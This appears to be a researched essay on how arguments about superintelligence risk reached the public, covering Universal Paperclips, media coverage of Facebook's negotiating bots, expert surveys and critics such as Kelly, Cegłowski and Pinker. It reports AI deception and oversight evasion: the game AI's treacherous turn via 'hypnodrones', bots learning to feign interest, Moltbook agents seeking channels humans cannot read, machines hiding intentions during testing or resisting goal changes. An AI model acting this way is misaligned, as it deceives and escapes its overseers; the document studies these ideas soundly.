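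The Verge's article was about *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game released on 9 October 2017 by Frank Lantz, a game designer who taught at New York University. He had read *Superintelligence* and spent time on LessWrong. About 450,000 people played the game in its first eleven days, and most of them finished it. The total later reached two million, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*. That is not far below the reported readership of Urban's posts.

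The player acts as the AI, at first clicking a button to make paperclips one at a time, selling them and buying wire. Profits buy machines that make paperclips automatically, and then computing power, which unlocks research. Humans allow the AI more computing power only as they come to trust it, so it earns their trust with good works such as curing male baldness and bringing about world peace. Later it releases "hypnodrones" that end human control, turns the Earth into paperclips, and sends self-copying probes into space, until it has used up enough matter to make about 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

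The game Universal Paperclips is a surprisingly faithful version of the argument. The goal is arbitrary, and money, computers and trust are useful only because they lead to more paperclips, so the player practises instrumental convergence without needing to know the term. The player's AI behaves well until it releases the hypnodrones, which is Bostrom's treacherous turn. The player also faces a control problem. Probes with more independence work better, but some of them undergo "value drift" and turn against the mission, and the player has to fight them. The main thing missing is the programmers' mistake, because the game begins after they have made it.

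Players may not have learned any of this. The reviewers quoted in 50 Years of Text Games thought the game was about capitalism, addiction, or games. Lantz told Bailiwick Express that he was an optimist about AI and that "a lot of people misunderstand Bostrom's point".

### Pictures of robots

A badly specified goal is hard to illustrate, so some publications used pictures of robots. Scientific American ran excerpts from an interview with Max Tegmark under the headline *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* and a picture of a robot arm. Tegmark's institute complains that some journalists are "obsessively fixated on robots". The World Economic Forum used a picture of a humanoid robot's hand working a switchboard to illustrate an article in which Muehlhauser asked readers not to think of AI as humanlike.

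The Future of Life Institute cited "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" as a typical headline and said that many AI researchers roll their eyes at it. Such articles, with their armed and evil-looking machines, combine the misconceptions that the danger lies in consciousness, in evil, and in robots. An AI with no body could still do harm through an internet connection, for example by making money on financial markets and paying people to do things for it.

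The picture of the robot also affects which objections seem good. In the article that Torres answered, Shermer argued that an "evil" AI would need traits such as vengefulness, which no programmer would bother to include. That is a strong argument against the robot in the picture, but not against a paperclip maximiser, which needs no vengefulness. Torres compared the maximiser to a bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward, which can wreck a city without having feelings.

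The proponents supplied some of this imagery themselves. Hawking and his co-authors opened their 2014 article by mentioning a Johnny Depp film. *Elon Musk and scientists agree*, The Verge's report on the January 2015 open letter, recalled that Musk had already expressed fears of a "Terminator-style future". The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) objected that most media reduce the issue to "Terminator-like scenarios", but it also described goal-seeking AI as "systems that literally have a mind of their own". The institute's myths page recommends an e-book for its "Terminator" scenario, which the page describes as more plausible than the film's.

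### Two open letters

In July 2015, six months after its letter on AI safety, the Future of Life Institute published a letter on autonomous weapons, which select and kill human targets without a person deciding each time. Hawking and Musk signed both. That autumn the institute summarised the case against such weapons, saying they would be ideal for assassinations, for subduing populations and for killing members of a chosen ethnic group, and that an arms race would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

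Autonomous weapons pose a different danger from the one Bostrom described. A drone that hunts down the people its owner wants dead has the goal its owner intended, and it needs no general intelligence. The remedies also differed, since the January letter asked for research and the July letter asked for a ban.

But people easily confused warnings about autonomous weapons with warnings about superintelligence, because the same institute and the same famous signatories were behind both. When Snopes described Musk's 2017 warning to American governors about an existential threat, it introduced him as someone who had warned that autonomous weapons could start an "AI arms race". In June 2018 a New York Times headline called his quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg about the existential danger of AI a "Feud Over Killer Robots". The institute also grouped the two dangers. Its myths page lists autonomous weapons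 first among the ways AI can be dangerous, and badly aligned superintelligence second. It had a reason to do so, since people could also lose control of autonomous weapons, which designers would make hard to switch off so that an enemy couldn't do it.

Some people may have thought the proponents wanted to stop AI because they confused the January 2015 letter, which asked for research, with Hawking and Musk's later call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Coverage of the January letter gives little support to the idea that reporters turned its request into a call to stop. The Verge quoted its aim of "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" under a headline about making sure that AI helps humanity, and even the more excitable reports described a call for safety. Musk also wanted regulation, and in July 2017 Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" naysayers, a label that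 doesn't fit people asking for research.

Popular accounts largely left out the hopeful side of the argument. Bostrom ended his 2003 paper by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from other dangers such as nanotechnology. By 2014 he was more cautious, but he still thought that success would be wonderful. The New Yorker titled its November 2015 profile of him *The Doomsday Invention*, though the line under the title gave both possibilities, "utopia or destruction".

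### The chatbots that Facebook did not shut down

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper about programs that negotiate. Two agents divided five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each agent had a private value for every item, adding up to 10 points, and an agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they had it practise against another model and rewarded it for the points it scored.

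When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the agents drifted away from human English, which the paper mentions in a sentence or two. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said there had been "no reward to sticking to English language". According to *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), the agents had a sort of shorthand, in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they held one agent fixed and followed every four rounds of reward training with a round of imitation.

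Facebook's experiment with negotiating agents became a worldwide story through small changes of wording. Facebook's blog post of 14 June said that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". An early report in TheWrap, *Facebook Project's Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers*, said that researchers "had to pause the experiment". On 14 July the design magazine Fast Co. Design published *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017), which added that the researchers had noticed the new language and "then they stopped it". The next day Musk told US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and ten days later he and Zuckerberg were arguing in public.

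By the end of July, news outlets were presenting Facebook's chatbots as dangerous. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking*, repeated The Independent's claim that the bots' language "remained mysterious to the humans that supposedly look after them". Gizmodo Australia collected other headlines, including one in which Facebook's engineers "panic, pull plug on AI", and noted that a robotics professor had told a tabloid that similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots. *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), in The Register, reported that The Sun had asked whether machines were taking over and that an Australian television channel had announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

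Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI after bots invent own* (2017) traced how the story reached India. Most Indian outlets copied a news agency, which cited the website Tech Times, which linked to the website Inquisitr, which had reused the bots' dialogue from Fast Co. Design. This left those outlets five steps from the researchers. The agency also said the episode happened days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, but Facebook had published the work more than a month before the quarrel.

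Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team had stopped some experiments and changed the settings, as AI researchers routinely do when a job isn't working. The word "stopped" was therefore partly true, as the Fast Co. Design writer Mark Wilson pointed out to BOOM, an Indian website. But the headlines misreported what the team had stopped and falsely gave fear as the reason.

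Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, told The Register that large corporate laboratories shared the responsibility with journalists because they promoted their results so aggressively. Facebook's blog post had claimed that its bots could "think intelligently about what to say".

The coverage also missed two details that bear on the argument. The researchers rewarded the agents for points but forgot to reward them for using English, so the agents earned points without keeping to it. That is a harmless case of a system doing what its makers specified instead of what they meant. The agents also learned to feign interest in an item worth nothing to them so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Lewis and colleagues stressed that nobody had designed this, and that the agents had learned to deceive "simply by trying to achieve their goals". This bluff is far from a treacherous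 turn, but it illustrates step 4 much better than two bots repeating "to me to me to me".

The story came back in early 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, seemed to be asking for private channels where humans couldn't read their messages. Kahn thought they were probably imitating science fiction and Reddit users, and reported that a researcher had linked two of the most viral screenshots to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps. Batra suspected that the 2017 headlines were in the bots' training data, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Those false reports about chatbots may have taught the bots to sound alarming.

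### Corrections, and a defence of the simple version

The proponents spent much of these years correcting people, and Russell did it most concisely. He and Dafoe wrote in MIT Technology Review that the risk comes from deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". This description doesn't mention robots, consciousness or a date, and it attributes the mistake to the people who choose the goal, as Bostrom had. It would also make a poor headline. In his reply, Etzioni agreed with them that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not withdraw his own argument.

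The simple version has a reasonable defence. A reader in 2015 who knew only that very capable AI might escape control and kill everybody still had the proponents' conclusion, and could support what they were asking for. The Future of Life Institute similarly argued that people need only think the risk is not negligible to support a modest amount of safety research, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify home insurance. Most homeowners buy that insurance without being able to explain how a fire spreads.

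But the defence of the simple version fails once somebody objects. A reader who has learned to fear evil robots has no reply when Shermer points out that nobody would program a computer to be vengeful, and might sensibly stop worrying. A reader who remembers Turry can reply that an AI could be dangerous without being vengeful. The simple version also misleads people about the news, because it makes two bots talking gibberish look like the start of a catastrophe and a bot that taught itself to bluff look unimportant.

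## Did AI researchers agree with the warnings?

Readers who could not judge the five steps themselves could still ask what AI researchers thought of them. Writers on both sides said the experts agreed with them. In March 2015, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* said that few people who worked in AI were "particularly worried about runaway superintelligence", based on interviews with three of them. Bostrom, on the other side, cited a survey.

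As early as 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and some of them answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

### Where "2040" came from

Bostrom ran his survey in 2012 and 2013 with Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI. The main results appeared in 2014, in a short paper and in *Superintelligence*, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave the full account. Bostrom and Müller asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents estimated the years by which the chance of it existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Assuming it would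 exist at some point, they then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
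| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone pooled | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The popular date, 2040, is the median in the bottom row, which pools all 170 answers, so groups with more replies have more influence on it. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the answers, or 42%, while the most-cited scientists supplied 17%. The pooled median was the same as the AGI group's and ten years earlier than that of the most-cited scientists. People go to a conference on general intelligence because they think it is worth pursuing, so the AGI group was hardly a neutral sample, and it also had the highest response rate.

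Urban and Alexander both used 2040. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that AI researchers "on average" expected an even chance of human-level AI by then. The date also appears in the wrong place on a page by AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI. Its *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited scientists, whose actual medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Somebody seems to have copied the pooled figures into the wrong row.

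The ten-year difference between the most-cited scientists and the pooled respondents is small for such a vague forecast. The pooled mean date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2081, because a few people gave very distant dates, and 4% of respondents thought the chance would never reach 50%. Pooling had a larger effect on the estimate of danger. Müller and Bostrom summarised the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome as about one in three, based on the pooled figure of 31%. The most-cited scientists put it at 21%, and their 8% for an extremely bad outcome was less than half the pooled estimate for that outcome.

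Although Muehlhauser had good reason to prefer the larger number, he told readers of the World Economic Forum's site that the top scientists' average estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was "just 8%". He also warned them not to rely on the average too much, since people who build search engines and military drones are not experts at long-range forecasting.

Refusals may also have skewed the results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If most of the people who did not answer agreed with him, the survey overstated how seriously the field took the subject. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them and got three more replies. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than their colleagues, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three replies were too few to draw a conclusion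 from.

### Eighty fellows and one question

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

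In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would be achieved. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni published these numbers in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, which covered the last two answers and 92.5% of the fellows. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* also reported the result and repeated some of the fellows' comments. One wrote that superintelligence was "Way, way, way more than 25 years" away, probably centuries,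 "But not never." Another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

Russell and Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked about a threat to humanity, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited scientists who answered Bostrom's survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher. Russell and Dafoe also argued that the two surveys agreed about timing, and the results support this. The most-cited scientists gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Someone who held both views would think superintelligence less likely than not by 2080, 64 years after Etzioni's poll, and would have chosen "more than 25 years" in that poll.

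They added that Etzioni's headline might as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". The joke is fair, though expecting something eventually is weaker than thinking it inevitable. They also read a little too much into the earlier survey, since "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction, and "more than half" of 29 people can mean as few as 15. Etzioni had the better sample on when superintelligence might arrive, with nearly three times as many eminent researchers and a higher response rate, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it.

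Etzioni answered on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email and Bostrom had accepted. He still thought his article had offered "unique data", and said of the rest of the dispute that "time will tell". He did not explain why 25 years should be the limit of the foreseeable future.

### Far off is not the same as safe

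A researcher's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century depends on two others: the chance that people build human-level AI by 2100, and the chance that it ends in catastrophe if they do. If a researcher accepts the most-cited scientists' 8% for the second and is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive by 2100, their estimate of the overall risk is about 7%. If they put the chance of arrival at only 50%, it is 4%. Etzioni had asked only about the arrival of superintelligence. The 20 fellows who answered "never" contradicted the warnings, because they thought there would be no superintelligence to fear, but the 54 who answered "more than 25 years" gave no view on whether it would be dangerous.

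The case for working on the problem now depends partly on how far off advanced AI is. Researchers who start decades early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine, and waiting would give them better tools and real systems to study. Bostrom and Muehlhauser replied that the work would take decades. Russell and Dafoe compared the problem to climate change, which they said nobody dismisses just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

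Russell and Dafoe also recalled that in September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that eminent scientists can be wrong about how far off a technology is. But Russell and Dafoe chose it because Rutherford was wrong, and AI researchers of the 1960s had made the opposite mistake of expecting advances too soon.

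Etzioni accepted much of this. He told Inverse, a technology news site, that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He and Bostrom disagreed about how urgent the work was, but the headline presented this as a disagreement about whether there was any danger.

### A better survey

Katja Grace, who had questioned Bostrom's formula for the speed of takeoff, led a larger survey in 2016, with Dafoe among her co-authors. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (about 22%) replied. Researchers didn't need to be interested in superintelligence to publish at those conferences, so the survey avoided the worst fault of the pooled sample.

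AI researchers also forecast when machines would meet a higher bar, being better than all humans at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a report by GovAI, an AI governance centre then at Oxford. On average, the researchers gave a 27% chance that the long-run result would be extremely good for humanity and a 9% chance that it would be extremely bad, a category that included human extinction.

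That 9% is close to the 8% from the most-cited scientists three years before, and half the pooled 18%. Two quite different samples of people doing technical work in AI therefore gave about the same number. A 9% chance of catastrophe is also much too high to support the claim that real experts were not worried.

However, an average can hide a lot of disagreement. In his Slate Star Codex post on the results, Alexander noted that several researchers were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. He concluded that AI researchers are "really unsure" and advised everyone to be less confident in claiming that no serious researcher believes something. The 9% is also an average rather than any particular researcher's estimate, and a minority of pessimists could have raised it.

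Grace and her colleagues also asked researchers how valuable it was to work on the danger now, compared with other problems in the field. Fewer than one in ten thought it more valuable, even though the researchers' average estimate of the danger was high. Etzioni's side could fairly have quoted the low priority researchers gave the problem, and Bostrom's side their high estimate of the danger.

### Ng, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton

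Reporters seldom had a survey available and usually called a well-known researcher. The researchers who came up most often were Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, and three leaders of neural network research, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

Ng was the most dismissive, and compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called the question "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". He was more afraid of hype, which he thought had already made AI research collapse several times by raising hopes that researchers could not meet. But when asked to clarify, he said that even if an uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it" and draw up precautions, as biologists had before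 genetic engineering became common.

Bengio told Popular Science that people in his field did worry about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it might confuse the public, drive off students and investors, and even lead someone who believed the warnings to attack researchers. David Krueger recalls that within a year or so, Bengio went from calling concern about AI catastrophe nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing, and thought it was about right to have a few people working on it.

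Hinton agreed with the sceptics about when human-level AI would arrive, and with the pessimists that it might well turn out badly, though for a different reason. In The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, he expected it no sooner than 2070 and thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

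Alexander's list of worried researchers includes ten living people, among them Russell, McAllester of the 2009 panel, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward). It also includes Turing and Good. Some were plainly alarmed. Sutton had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". But Alexander included people who believed in either a near-term singularity or extreme risk, and these are different beliefs. Moravec, for example, expected machines to replace us and welcomed them as our heirs. The list is therefore better evidence that serious researchers accepted step 2 of the argument, that AI could soon far surpass us, than step 5, that it could be fatal.

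Alexander also thought the two camps hardly differed in practice. Both wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work, without panic or bans. He thought the remaining difference was about how quickly AI would take off, since anyone who expected a slow takeoff could deal with the problem when it came. He was largely right in 2015, partly because nobody prominent was asking the field to give anything up.

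Krueger's memories of the laboratories fit the survey better than they fit either camp's account. He recalls that researchers dismissed *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". Even after they became polite, he would tell strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and describe a computer vision project. He felt treated like a cult member. Krueger had been in the minority and wrote this about ten years later, and such memories tend to become starker with time. Still, researchers who saw some chance of disaster, but thought it was decades away and a lower priority than their own work, would have behaved much like this.

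### What researchers have said since

Some researchers' forecasts at first moved later, away from the warnings. In a 2019 follow-up survey, reported by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), newly contacted researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, practically the same as in 2016. Among researchers who answered both surveys, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076.

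*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023, after large language models had arrived. It put the even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction was about 5% (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). This doesn't show that worry fell from 2016, when the average was 9%, because a few pessimists affect an average more than a median.

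Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds in 2023. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers, and Fortune (2023) reported mixed reactions from colleagues. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had forced out, objected that he was worrying about something further off while passing over discrimination and hate speech, which were already hurting people. Later that month Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories of a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Eight years earlier Bengio had called that kind of talk fear-mongering. LeCun did not change his mind. Ng wrote that he still did not see how AI would cause extinction, but that he felt obliged to ask people who did because he thought highly of some of them.

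Surveys still disagree, mostly because they put different questions to different people. Mitchell complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Grace's team left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% put existential risk first. This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a researcher can hold that estimate and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

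What researchers ask for has also changed. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a call from the Future of Life Institute to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

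Like Alexander's list, signatures give the number of researchers who agreed but not the share. A survey can give the share, and Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2015, Alexander had written that sceptics and believers both opposed bans on AI research.

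## What did the critics argue?

The surveys recorded what researchers expected but rarely why. The public learned the reasons for doubt mostly from essays and talks by critics, including a psychologist, a roboticist, a web developer and the founding editor of *Wired*. Some had read Bostrom closely. Others were responding to Musk and Hawking, or to newspaper accounts of what they had said, and objected to claims Bostrom had never made.

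Several of these critics took part in a discussion on Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes conversations with scientists and writers. In November 2014 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, visited Brockman with the news about Musk and Hawking on his mind and talked for an hour. Brockman published the talk as *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) and asked for comments. Eighteen people responded, including Pinker, Shermer, Russell, Kevin Kelly and Rodney Brooks.

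Lanier liked AI techniques and had worked on face recognition himself. He objected to the story people told about them, in which engineers are creating a new kind of being that will take over. He thought this story did harm whether people welcomed the takeover or dreaded it. His best example was machine translation. The programs match new text against examples from millions of human translators, whose work companies collect every day without paying them. If people see the result as the achievement of an intelligent machine, they forget the translators. Lanier compared this to telling labourers that their pyramid is for a god when it serves an elite.

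Lanier also offered a thought experiment in which somebody works out how to print cheap assassination drones. The deaths are the same whether the drones are sent by teenagers, terrorists or an AI, so he concluded that society should worry about the drones and that worrying about the AI was "a massive misdirection".

He was partly right, since keeping lethal tools scarce protects people from both murderers and machines. But he assumed that the drones do the same things in both cases, which ignores everything an intelligent controller could add, such as finding another weapon once the police have collected the drones. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) compared this, in a footnote, to crediting humanity's rule over the planet to our hands and not our brains.

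Some of the comments addressed only the popular version of the argument. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that the worriers offered just "a prediction based on Moore's law", the trend towards ever cheaper computing power, but Bostrom had made a different argument. Kelly could not see what an AI would gain by making itself impossible to reprogram. MIRI replied that a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer if somebody changes that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Kelly had also written that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, and MIRI's reply mentioned Knight Capital, a trading firm whose algorithms nearly bankrupted it before anyone could react.

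### Is intelligence one quantity?

Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) became the best-known statement of a more serious objection. Long Now, an organisation Kelly co-founded, called it "widely-shared" in a notice titled *The AI Cargo Cult*. Kelly listed five myths about AI and answered them with five "heresies", the first of which is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. If that is right, there is no single quantity for an intelligence explosion to increase. Hanson and Davis had made similar points against Bostrom's book.

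*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, disputes the argument that one mind can't be plainly more intelligent than another because intelligence involves many skills. Playing centre field in baseball also takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting, yet every major league centre fielder is plainly better at it than the blogger because they are better at every one of those skills.

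Suppose a machine scores 9 and 4 on two mental skills and a person scores 5 and 6. If the skills count equally, the machine has the higher average, 6.5 to 5.5. If the second skill counts for 80%, the person does, 5.8 to 5.0. Kelly is right that "smarter" has no fixed meaning here. But if the machine's second score rises to 7, it has the higher average whatever the weights are. One commenter on the post asked whether anybody can list the skills that make up intelligence as confidently as a coach can list those of a centre fielder. Nobody can, but if a machine beat people at every mental task anyone thought to set, there would be little room to dispute that it was smarter.

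The blogger's conclusion favours Kelly more than the reply first suggests. If machines pass us in one skill after another, there is no single moment at which they become superintelligent, and the leap Urban described, from village idiot to past Einstein, would not happen. That is a problem for the popular picture of takeoff, but less of one for step 5, because a machine need not lead in every skill to be dangerous. Bostrom listed six skills that would matter in a takeover, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation, and a machine could be better than us at all six while still being bad at others, such as comedy.

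Kelly's last heresy, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, got less attention and is harder to answer. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a similar case in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. He said that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because the ability belongs to a whole civilisation. Matthew Gray, who answered him point by point in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, thought he had this backwards. Gray argued that a rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins, who would share each new insight at once and start with everything humanity has written down. That would supply the expertise and knowledge, but not the factory needed to make the chip.

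Cegłowski also doubted that an AI could develop quickly, since children need years of contact with the world. Gray answered with a calculation about doctors. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has seen 100,000, which is roughly the number Britain's health service sees in 3.6 hours. A program that learned from one year of its records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice. This works where people have already recorded the experience, but not for a new drug, whose effects somebody has to wait to observe.

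Cegłowski's most direct attack on step 2 was an analogy with brain surgery. He argued that no surgeon can find the part of their own brain that is good at surgery, operate on it, and become better at operating on it. He suspected that AI systems were as tangled as brains, which was close to Hanson's objection. Gray replied that a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install it and restart. AI companies use their models to build the next ones, which suggests that self-improvement doesn't depend on changing one special part, though how fast it can happen is still in dispute.

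### Would a clever machine want something so stupid?

Many readers first react to the paperclip maximiser by thinking that nothing so intelligent could have such a silly goal. Cegłowski made this objection humorously. He thought that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that a real paperclip maximiser would write poems about paperclips or quarrel about them online. He also recalled that his roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, lay around playing *World of Warcraft* "between bong rips".

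Gray compared the machine to a company that cares only about its value to shareholders and makes complicated plans to serve that simple goal. A machine that ranks its options by the number of paperclips they will produce would likewise build a factory rather than write a poem. Gray partly accepted the argument about the roommate. People don't pursue one goal to the limit, which suggests that designers could build AI with limited ambitions. But they would have to work out how, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness" and nobody earns much from a machine that does as little as it can.

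This objection tests step 3, and Gray answered it only in part. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and the company example shows that complicated means can serve a simple end. But Cegłowski was arguing about what is likely. The goals of a very capable system depend on how people make it, so nobody could settle that question by reasoning alone in 2016.

Pinker's complaint about "alpha-male psychology" addressed only the popular version of the argument. He made it on Edge in 2014 and again in his answer to the site's 2015 question about machines that think, which drew nearly 200 answers, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. In the 2015 answer he added that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anybody. Shermer quoted the passage in Scientific American in 2017 and, citing the science writer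 Michael Chorost, added that a computer that "wants" something must have emotions. Torres, answering a longer article by Shermer in *Skeptic* magazine, asked, borrowing the question from the scholar Olle Häggström, whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target. Shermer had no good answer available, because his argument depended entirely on the word "wants".

### Table saws and off switches

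Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would forget to build safeguards into AI as they developed it, since this would take only the common sense that went into food processors, table saws and cars. He argued that people who fear a machine pursuing one goal at the expense of others, such as human safety, assume that AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions. Pinker expected slow progress, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

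Shermer agreed, and quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, who asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested they would then turn the computers off. Shermer also mentioned that Google's DeepMind had developed an off switch, called the "big red button".

Here the critics were disputing Bostrom's argument, whether or not they had him in mind. His case for alarm relies on a takeoff too fast for trial and error, or on a machine that hides its intentions from the people testing it. Torres, replying to Pinker, concentrated on speed, arguing that an AI might design a better AI, whereas cars can't design better cars. Torres also argued that a nearly correct goal may not be good enough, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number doesn't reach somebody who is 90% like your friend. The stronger reply to Pinker, which Torres did not use, is the treacherous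 turn, in which a machine behaves well during testing to hide its intentions. Pinker's argument holds for machines that don't do this, which in 2015 included every existing machine.

One of Cegłowski's reasons for dismissing the subject undermined the case made by Pinker, a fellow critic. Cegłowski argued that "We can't build anything right", not even a secure webcam, so nobody could write a perfect moral code for a machine that keeps redesigning itself. But if programmers are that careless, their safeguards will not be as reliable as the guard on a table saw. Gray agreed with Cegłowski's premise but drew the opposite lesson, that since nobody should try to solve ethics on the first attempt, researchers should look for ways to build AI that does limited tasks and tolerates mistakes.

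The two sides were still talking in 2020, when Pinker and Russell debated the danger on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. Shermer interviewed Russell the same month. Skeptic summarised Russell's proposal to design machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Pinker expected engineers to invent safeguards of this sort, but Russell did not think common sense alone would produce them. He thought the field had to rebuild AI on a new foundation.

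### Why clever people might believe it anyway

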